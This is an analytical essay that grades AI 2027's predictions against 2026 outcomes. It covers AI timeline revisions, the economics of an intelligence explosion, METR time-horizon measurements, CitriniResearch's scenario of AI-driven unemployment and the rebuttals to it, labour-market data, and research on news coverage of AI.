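The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, published its first assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in February 2026. Most of the outcomes below come from it or from August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The time-horizon result comes from METR's November measurements, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

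| Prediction | What happened | Compared with the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025: AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults | The best score was 74.5% | Behind |
| June 2025: the leading AI company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI was worth that in October | Behind |
| Late 2025: the leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
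| Late 2025: the leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were within about two months of each other | Closer race |
| Early 2026: AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster | The authors estimated less in February, but METR's autumn figures for Anthropic imply more | Behind, then ahead |
| Mid-2026: Chinese models are about six months behind | They were about seven months behind | On pace |
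| Mid-2026: China starts to nationalise its AI research | The authors had seen no sign of it by August | Did not happen |
| End of 2026: AI's 80% time horizon is about three working weeks | In November it was about one working week, probably at the easier 50% level | Behind |
| End of 2026: the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion | Anthropic was worth about $1.2 trillion on 20 November | Behind |

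In February the authors concluded that progress on their numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%. By August they put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the method, and named public attention to AI as their biggest error; the results of the survey they had chosen to measure it hadn't changed.

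The faulty graph also affected the grading. AI's time horizons were growing at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the graph, but at 104% when measured against a typical simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027.

The forecasters graded themselves and may have been lenient, but they published their spreadsheet and reported clear failures such as the one about China. A bigger limitation is that these predictions hardly test self-acceleration. *AI 2027* explains that its account of 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on extending existing trends in a straight line, and that AI's effect on research begins to dominate only in 2027. Someone who thought AI would never speed up its own development could have made most of the same predictions.

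### Four revisions in a year

AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts repeatedly. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median forecast for the full automation of coding roughly three to five years later. Most of the change came from better modeling of how AI speeds up research, not from new events. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

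By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred a method based on "coding uplift", meaning how many times as fast engineers work with AI as without it. They assume that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI. On those estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so companies would reach that point in May 2028.

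The answer depends on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. A METR study estimated it at 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives a date of spring 2030. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest rapid growth, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but AI Futures Project notes that the first figure is a median among thirty heavy users of the company's coding tool, while the second is a different kind of average. An earlier METR experiment also found that programmers misjudged their own speed.

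The latest and most consequential revision came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" and would be easier to score if it specified how long a delay counts as substantial.

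### *AI 2040* and physical limits

In July 2026 the same group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which things go well. Governments and companies slow research down, laboratories disclose more about their work, and more companies and countries share power. The group intended *AI 2027* to be accurate, not to recommend anything. *AI 2040* describes what would happen if people followed the group's advice, so it can be scored as a forecast only if they do.

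George Hotz, an engineer whose company makes driver-assistance hardware, attacked both scenarios in a blog post, *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026). He argues that intelligence is the bottleneck for only a few things. A chip takes three months to make, and people are barely involved, so smarter people wouldn't speed it up much. A cargo ship from China takes three weeks no matter who plans the voyage. He adds that parts arrive wrong, fail after twenty minutes or warp in the oven.

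These are good reasons to doubt the later chapters of *AI 2027*, in which robots build more robots from 2028. They are weaker reasons to doubt its account of 2027, when the gains come from better software running on chips that OpenBrain already owns. Even then, researchers must train models to test their ideas, so the number of chips limits how many experiments they can run.

### When feedback leads to an explosion

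Good's argument left open whether each improvement would make the next one come sooner. Economists who study research express the condition in one equation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that doubling *A* doubles the research effort. Then:

(d*A*/d*t*) ÷ *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

The left side is the speed of progress, expressed as a growth rate. The return to research effort, *λ*, measures how much more progress extra effort brings, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *λ* is larger than *β*, growth speeds up as *A* rises, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

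If *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 0.5, the extra effort from a doubling of *A* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^0.75, or 1.68. This is less than 2 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The remaining ideas are also harder, which divides the speed by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Progress is therefore 1.19 times as fast as before, and the next doubling takes 84% as long as the last. With *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.75, each doubling takes 119% as long as the one before.

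Small differences add up. If the first doubling takes a year:

| | *λ* = 0.75, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = *β* | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling | 2.5 months | 12 months | 57 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 5.2 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

An explosion in this sense can still be slow. Even in the first column, a thousandfold improvement takes five years, so someone who expects superintelligence within a year of automated coding must assume a larger gap between *λ* and *β*, or a much shorter first doubling.

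The assumption that effort doubles with *A* is also generous. Copies of an AI researcher can all use the same ideas, but they have to divide the available chips among their experiments. If effective effort therefore grows only with the square root of *A*, the exponent is ½ × 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.125, and each doubling takes 9% longer than the last. Progress then slows down even with the same values of *λ* and *β* that gave an explosion before, so the outcome can depend on the supply of chips.

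### What time horizons can show

METR's time horizon, the most widely used measure of AI progress, is the task length at which an AI's success rate falls to 50%. METR measures task length by timing skilled people, then fits an S-shaped curve of each AI's success against task length, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates the measure with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It was about seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

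Regular doubling doesn't show that AI is accelerating itself, because people could produce it by adding money and chips at a regular rate. A falling doubling time is stronger evidence, though extra spending can cause that too.

The doubling time is also more reliable than the horizons. METR estimates how long a task takes people using only successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the failures and other uncertainty in the human times, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR had timed unusually fast or slow people throughout, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

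The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable if it was based on the tasks used before the November update.

Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid growth in horizons between two and thirty minutes may have been an artefact of measuring ability by task length. That can't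 explain growth since then, because today's horizons are far longer than thirty minutes.

The November update also included tasks that a computer can't mark. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research needs this kind of judgement to decide which experiments are worth the computing time.

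### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without help, 46% of the research tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

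OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on real research tasks of around three hours. On METR's tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra manages about a week of work, roughly thirteen times as long. Real tasks come with vague instructions and unfamiliar code, and the researchers may use quicker tools for the easiest ones. If the length of real research task that the agents can manage also doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach a week in a little over a year.

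If AI did 46% of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would be 1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.85 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work, so large accelerations depend on automating the last and hardest tasks.

Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and it attributed one unusually good model to more computing power and investment. However, The News International reported that in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent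 gains. The situation may have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term more loosely. The October report is stronger evidence because it included measurements.

The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR researchers spent eleven weeks examining its internal data and interviewing staff, and published their findings on 5 November. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a combined score from many tests had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year since, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about how hard the test questions are gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

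METR concluded that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the change, but the public version leaves out the evidence for this. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speedup is five months ahead of the scenario.

The 50% speed-up in *AI 2027* applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress in the story. If computing power grew as before, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which OpenBrain doesn't achieve until 2027.

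In the equation, an explosion requires the growth rate to keep rising as AI improves. A single jump from 15 points a year to 29, in about a year of data, can't show that, because good coding agents could double the speed of research once without increasing it further.

### Naam's case against an imminent explosion

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that no intelligence explosion was near. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the argument:

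- AI can do only short pieces of AI research on its own.
- Returns diminish, so each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before.
- For the same reason, faster progress needs exponentially more chips and money.
- Nothing yet shows that AI progress is accelerating.

The last point has held up least well, since METR's report on Anthropic appeared less than six weeks later. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, two economists who also doubt that an explosion is likely, agree that progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. They conclude from a model of self-improving AI that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find.

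An explosion is still possible if ideas get harder to find, because that only means *β* is above zero, and a slowdown requires *β* to be larger than *λ*. Past estimates are also hard to apply to the future, because people did most of the research in the data. If AI can now try thousands of approaches that no person had time for, the return to effort may change.

Naam's point about resources is stronger, and Lifland partly accepts it. Lifland told AXRP that investment, chip production and hiring can't keep growing at their recent rates for more than a few years. If AI hasn't automated much research by then, he expects progress to slow. Both expect the rapid spending to end, but they disagree about whether AI will take over enough of the research first.

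In reply to Naam's first point, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit sums in 2023 to solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours this autumn. In both fields, he thinks, persistence and ideas from neighbouring subjects produce many easy gains, and AI can practise on thousands of problems whose answers a computer can check.

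In the six months to early December, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. These results show that current methods can produce important new ideas. They also count against Naam's argument, in a follow-up post, that large teams of agents achieve less than people believe. So does the work of dozens of Anthropic's agents, which in September, under one researcher, wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

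But AI research is harder to check than mathematics. A computer can verify a finished proof with little computation, and the proof stays correct. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can take thousands of chips running for weeks. Patel is probably right about the parts of AI research with quick, reliable tests, such as making code run faster. METR's failed test designs suggest that the rest may take longer.

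### What forecasters expect

Most forecasters outside the AI companies gave much later dates this spring. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026).

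Those dates aren't directly comparable with Kokotajlo's. AI could be better than people at AI research long before it was better at every office job, and a single occupation that people still did better would delay the institute's milestone. The institute also finished its poll in May, before most of this year's results in mathematics and before METR's report on Anthropic.

Forecasters have recently overestimated some measures of AI progress and underestimated others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that AI Digest ran for 2025. Forecasters in the survey expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. According to AI Futures Project, they also expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to be about half of what it turned out to be.

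## Testing the prediction of sudden economic disruption

Faster AI research doesn't by itself put anyone out of work. CitriniResearch's memo describes in detail how AI could cause mass unemployment, and readers can already check some of its dates and figures for 2026. The memo is a scenario, so a wrong date doesn't refute it, but comparing its figures with actual data shows whether the economy is on the path it describes.

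### The chain from cheaper AI to mortgages

CitriniResearch's scenario starts with software purchases. AI coding tools improve so much in late 2025 that a good developer can copy the main functions of a business program in weeks. A manager due to renew a $500,000 software contract asks whether the company could build its own version. In one anecdote, the supplier keeps its customer only by offering a 30% discount. Software firms lose revenue and cut staff, and companies in other industries soon use AI to cut staff too.

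AI will cause mass layoffs only if it can do most of a person's job and customers don't buy much more of the work as it gets cheaper. If one lawyer with AI can review as many contracts as two could before, a law firm needs fewer lawyers only if clients order less than twice as many reviews. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers rose for twenty years. CitriniResearch accepts that example but argues that the new jobs created in the past needed people, whereas AI will be able to do the next new jobs too. Most of the memo depends on this claim, and nobody can test it until those jobs exist.

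The prediction also requires dismissed workers to spend less for a long time. The memo's example is a product manager who earned $180,000 a year and now earns $45,000 driving for Uber. CitriniResearch estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending, on things like holidays and restaurants, by 3–4%. That looks high, because CitriniResearch also says that white-collar workers account for about 75% of such spending. If 2% of them stopped it completely, the loss would be 1.5%. For the loss to be larger, layoffs would have to fall mainly on the best paid, or people who still have jobs would have to cut their spending out of fear, and the memo describes both.

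The prediction next requires companies with falling sales to buy more AI instead of cutting it along with everything else. There is some evidence that a recession can speed up automation. The economists Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found in 2018 that employers in the American cities hit hardest by the 2008 recession raised the skill requirements in their job adverts more than employers elsewhere did, and also invested more in computers.

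The software loans are a problem only if many borrowers default together and the lenders can't absorb the losses. In the memo, the big private lenders say software makes up 7–13% of their assets. If the share is 10%, half of the loans default, and lenders recover 58 cents on the dollar (the value of the memo's Zendesk loan after its default), the lenders lose 2.1% of their assets. CitriniResearch agrees that they should be able to survive that. It worries more about life insurers, which hold some of these loans and have less room for losses. An insurer with the same mix of assets, and $7 of its own capital for every $100 of assets, would lose 30% of that capital. Regulators might then make it raise money or sell assets when few people wanted to buy.

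The memo's scenario is least convincing on mortgages. A bank loses money on a mortgage if the borrower can't pay *and* the house is worth less than the debt. The memo's borrowers put down 20%, and the largest fall in house prices it mentions is 11% in a year, in San Francisco. A house bought for $1 million with an $800,000 loan would still be worth $890,000 after that fall, so an owner who lost a job could sell it and repay the bank. Prices would have to fall roughly twice as far before ordinary defaults cost lenders much. CitriniResearch claims only that a full mortgage crisis may be coming, not that one has begun by June 2028.

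### Where the lost wages go

Lost wages don't automatically reduce total spending, because somebody else receives the money. When the company in the memo's example replaces staff with AI, its workers lose $30 million a year, its AI suppliers gain $15 million, and its owners keep the other $15 million.

Assume that the workers used to spend all of their wages and that the AI suppliers spend everything they receive on chips, electricity and staff. The result then depends on the owners:

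| What the owners do with their $15 million | New spending by suppliers and owners | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Spend or invest all of it | $30 million | None |
| Spend or invest a third of it | $20 million | −$10 million |
| Keep all of it as cash | $15 million | −$15 million |

Money that the owners save isn't necessarily lost to the economy, since a bank may lend it to someone building a house. Total spending falls only if nobody borrows and spends what the owners saved. The Federal Reserve can encourage borrowing by cutting interest rates. Spending can also leave the country. If the AI suppliers buy their chips in Taiwan, the money supports jobs there rather than in the United States.

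The fall in spending would eventually stop on its own, although CitriniResearch describes its loop as one "with no natural brake". If each lost dollar of sales leads people to cut their own spending by another 50 cents, the $15 million loss grows to $30 million and stops there. Spending would keep falling only if AI kept improving and caused new layoffs.

Krugman expects AI to lower prices, which would leave people who keep their jobs with more to spend. He couldn't think of a case in which new technology caused a financial crisis by disrupting an industry. Streaming, for example, destroyed video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession. He allows one exception, in which the losers are so deep in debt that they have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs, but he saw no evidence of it. The second half of the memo, about software loans and mortgages,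 in effect describes this exception, so the disagreement is mainly about how much debt the losers would have.

### Citadel Securities' reply

The best-known rebuttal, Citadel Securities' *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), appeared two days after the memo. It makes four main points.

Job adverts for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. This counted against the view that AI was already destroying programming jobs, but it was weak evidence against the memo, in which white-collar openings collapse only in late 2026. The rise was also from a low base. In mid-2025, software adverts on the job site Indeed were about a third below their pre-pandemic level.

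Citadel Securities also pointed out that the share of Americans using AI at work every day had hardly changed. This survey result is good evidence that displacement wasn't imminent in February. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users have less to gain. That pattern is less helpful as evidence, because nobody can tell from the early part of a curve how high it will go. Counting users can understate the amount of work AI does, since a company might replace a whole customer service department with software that three people supervise. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, so customers were buying far more AI even if the share of daily users was steady.

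The third point is that replacing office workers on a large scale would take vastly more computing power, and the extra demand would raise its price. Companies would stop replacing people with AI for any task where AI became more expensive. Whether this would happen soon depends on how much cheaper AI is to begin with, and the memo's figures for that are inconsistent. In one passage, an AI agent replaces the $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, so its price could rise 75-fold before the person was cheaper. But the company whose workers lose $30 million spends $20 million a year on AI to save $15 million overall, so a 75% rise in AI prices would eliminate the saving. The shortage of electricity for new data centres makes such price rises plausible, though better software could reduce the computing power each task needs.

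Finally, Citadel Securities argues that AI is a positive supply shock, which lets companies produce more at lower cost. Prices fall or profits rise, and either gives somebody more to spend. Measured output is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so if it grows, at least one of them must have grown too. This is a sound objection to the memo's "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. But it doesn't rule out a recession, because the sum also holds when output falls, and the memo's economy starts shrinking in 2027. If owners try to save more and nobody wants to borrow, companies can't sell everything they make, so they cut production.

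Citadel Securities overstates what a lasting fall in demand would require. Its conditions include almost total replacement of labour, hardly any new investment and no response from the government. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 without any of these. The government's response does matter, however. Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package within weeks of the first pandemic shutdowns in 2020, while politicians in the memo are still arguing in mid-2028 about what to do.

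Citadel Securities, a trading firm, wrote its reply for professional clients, with a notice that it isn't investment research. Five days before the memo appeared, the firm's strategist Frank Flight had already disputed the story of AI job losses in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (Flight, 2026) and warned that inflation was more likely to rise than investors thought. Clients who had traded on that advice would probably have lost money if bond investors had believed the memo's story of falling demand. Flight also changes his market calls. According to Citadel Securities' *In the Media*, Bloomberg reported in August that he had reversed a bearish view on long-term bonds. CitriniResearch sells research to investors, so neither side was disinterested, and their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

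### The Engels' pause

The best historical defence of the memo is the "Engels' pause", which the economist Robert Allen named after Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels. In a 2009 paper, Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Most of the gains from the new machines went to the owners. Wages then caught up, rising faster than output per worker for the rest of the century. But the pause lasted 60 years, longer than a working life, so a weaver who started work in 1790 did not benefit from the later rise.

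Lichtenberg reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised this precedent with the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong, who had sided with Citadel Securities but thought a more nuanced version of the memo's argument might hold. In February, analysts at the Bank of America Institute had noticed a similar pattern in the United States, where productivity gains were going into profits and labour's share of national income was falling.

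But Britain didn't suffer a sixty-year slump during the pause. Business owners invested much of their profit in more machines, mills and canals, which kept total spending up and eventually raised wages. The episode is good evidence that AI could make a country richer while most workers gain little, and evidence against the claim that this must make demand collapse.

A defender of the memo could reply that workers in 1800 didn't have thirty-year mortgages. Households now borrow on the assumption that their incomes will hold up, so a long pause in wages might do more financial damage than it did then. This is the strongest version of the argument, and it would be worrying even if unemployment stayed far below 10%, but it describes a slower process than the memo does. Allen told Armstrong that he dates the current American and British pause to the early 1970s, long before modern AI. In the memo's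 scenario, labour's share of GDP falls from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024, and then about sixteen times as fast, to 46% by 2028.

### The memo's dates against the record

In the memo, share prices are near their peak by October 2026 and the job market has begun to crack. The part about share prices was nearly right, as the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 on 6 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).

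The job market moved in the opposite direction from the memo's prediction. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) reports that openings were at their highest since May 2024. About 6.9 million people were unemployed in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), or roughly 0.9 for each October opening. The memo predicted 5.5 million openings and 1.7 unemployed people for each one, or about 9.4 million unemployed people, which would be an unemployment rate of 5.4% in today's labour force.

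CitriniResearch also expected the losses to be concentrated in office work. Yet Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, found that October's increase in openings came largely from fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. The national increase was only 214,000, so openings in the rest of the economy fell slightly. These are one month's changes, and employers don't fill every job they advertise.

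The memo was more accurate about pay. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that hourly wages grew by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%.

| The memo's claim for 2026 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The S&P 500 approaches 8,000 by October | It closed at 7,819 on 6 October, about 2% short | Xinhua |
| The Nasdaq passes 30,000 by October | The Nasdaq Composite set a record of 27,600 on 6 October, 8% short | Xinhua |
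| Job openings fall below 5.5 million | 7.7 million in October | ABC News |
| White-collar openings collapse | They rose in October | Irwin |
| Real wages fall for most of the year | They were down about 0.7% over the year to November | Rainey |
| The ten-year government bond yield starts to fall from 4.3% | It was about 5.28% on 6 October | Xinhua |
| ServiceNow's growth in new contracts slows from 23% to 14%, and it cuts 15% of its staff | Unverified | ServiceNow's third-quarter report would settle it |

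Whether the Nasdaq claim held depends on which index CitriniResearch meant. The narrower Nasdaq-100 stood at 29,315 in late October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 closes up 0.67% as Nasdaq leads the broad market higher* (2026). Technology shares had fallen sharply on several days by then, so the index may have passed 30,000 earlier in the month.

The memo's nearly correct forecast for the S&P 500 is weak evidence for its mechanism. The index had to rise only about 13% from its February level, which anyone optimistic about AI might have predicted. The memo has shares rising because companies replace staff and keep the savings, but they actually rose while layoffs were close to a record low. The apparent match in timing is weak evidence too. The memo has shares peaking in October, and ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 had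 fallen on five of the six trading days after its record. But the fall on October 14 followed news of rising inflation, which is the opposite of what the memo describes.

The fall in real wages is the best example of an outcome that matched the prediction but had a different cause. CitriniResearch expected displaced office workers to compete for other jobs and push pay down. In 2026 prices rose quickly, partly because war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz and caused an energy crisis, which the Bank for International Settlements' *Progress and peril* describes. Slower pay growth also contributed. In a post Rainey quotes, the economist Heather Long said it was the slowest in more than five years. AI may have had some effect on that slowdown.

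The same caution applies to Flight. Inflation and bond yields rose, as he had warned, but he wrote before the war began and expected AI spending, tariffs and lower immigration to cause the increases.

The ServiceNow claim would be a more useful test than the share indexes because it is specific to the mechanism the memo describes. The company charges for each user, so a customer that dismisses 15% of its staff can cancel 15% of its licences. A slowdown would support the memo if customers had cancelled licences because they had fewer employees, but not if they had switched to a cheaper rival, which would be ordinary competition.

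### Jobs, adoption and productivity at the end of 2026

Unemployment fell from 4.28% when Citadel Securities replied to the memo to 4.0% in November. Employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026 up to October, but they lost 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The government also lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000. These changes reduce the 2026 average to about 71,000 jobs a month, still far above the 2025 average of 9,700.

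Economists disagreed about the November jobs report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wanted a job had one and employers couldn't find more people. Long called it "shockingly weak". CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation, which could slow hiring even without AI.

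Unemployment fell partly because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. The official rate leaves out anyone who isn't looking for work, so that million could include discouraged office workers as well as people who retired or left the country. Even if all of them were counted as unemployed, the rate would be only about 4.6%.

The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), used payroll records covering millions of Americans. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The study controlled for events that affected a whole company, such as a bad year for sales. But the decline began around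 the time ChatGPT appeared, when AI could do few complete jobs and technology firms were ending a hiring boom. The study predates the AI agents of 2026, so it can't measure their effect on entry-level hiring.

Call centres are a clearer case. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026), puts employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This resembles what happens to the product manager in the memo, though on a much smaller scale and over almost three years. In the Philippines, however, the industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

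Businesses are adopting AI gradually. About a quarter of American firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In the third quarter, 16% of employees told the polling company Gallup that they used AI at work every day. The consulting firm McKinsey found in August that AI had affected operating profit at 37% of companies, no more than before. These figures support what Citadel Securities wrote about adoption in February and are hard to reconcile with a memo in which nearly every large company is replacing staff with AI by the end of the year.

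The productivity figures are harder to interpret. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. Adding 86,000 jobs a month increases employment by only about 0.6% a year, so output per worker must have risen quickly. Andrew Husby, an economist at the bank BNP Paribas, sees a "new normal" in which more of the growth comes from productivity and less from hiring. This resembles an early stage of the memo's story, but one quarter's output can be misleading, and building data centres adds to output whether or not anyone uses AI well. Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimated that the construction had raised GDP by about 0.3%, with most of the money going on imports. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

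Small gains so far do not rule out large ones later. Citi Institute's *Exec-X* (2026) cites research by the economist Paul David, who found that electricity did little for productivity until it supplied half of industry's power. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor, and only later redesigned their buildings around many small motors. Companies may similarly need years to reorganise work around AI, which would give workers more time to adjust than they would have under the memo's timeline.

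### What the figures could miss

A company can shrink without laying anyone off by not replacing workers who quit. About 2.1% of American workers quit their jobs each month, according to Irwin. If a firm with 1,000 employees lost people at that rate and replaced none of them, it would have about 775 left after a year. This would harm the people it would otherwise have hired, many of them young. Long describes the current job market as "low hire, low fire", which fits this pattern. High interest rates would produce the same pattern, so economists need to compare occupations whose work AI can do with similar ones whose work it can't.

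Large changes in small groups can also be hard to see in national totals. If an occupation with 2% of all jobs lost a quarter of them, and none of those workers found other work, unemployment would rise by only half a percentage point. That would be a disaster for the occupation, but the national rate could move that much for many other reasons. People who take worse jobs aren't counted as unemployed. The government counts the memo's product manager as employed from her first week of driving for Uber, although her income has fallen by three-quarters.

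The figures may also lag behind events. CitriniResearch expects well-paid workers to live on their savings for two or three quarters before cutting back, so a wave of layoffs this autumn might not reduce spending until the middle of 2027. Layoffs should show up sooner, but the layoff rate in October was only 1%. Shumer thought the upheaval would probably take less than a year, which leaves two months. In CitriniResearch's memo, a recession arrives by the second quarter of 2027, and new weekly claims for unemployment benefit, which the government publishes every Thursday, jump to 487,000 in the third quarter.

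## How journalists can separate forecasts from reporting

The figures that could confirm or contradict CitriniResearch's story come out monthly, but journalists have to cover an essay within hours of its spreading. Many people who work in AI think they do this badly. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, computer scientists and technologists complain in private that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". The article also says research gives some support to nearly the opposite complaint, that reporters are too uncritical.

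### What studies of AI coverage have measured

In 2017 Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published a study of AI coverage in *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* that the coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Hernandes and Corsi (2024) add in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* that the optimism was mainly about healthcare and education, and that worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI were rising.

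One reason for the optimism may be where reporters get their stories. In 2018 J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined eight months of AI articles in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly senior executives, nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on governments. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

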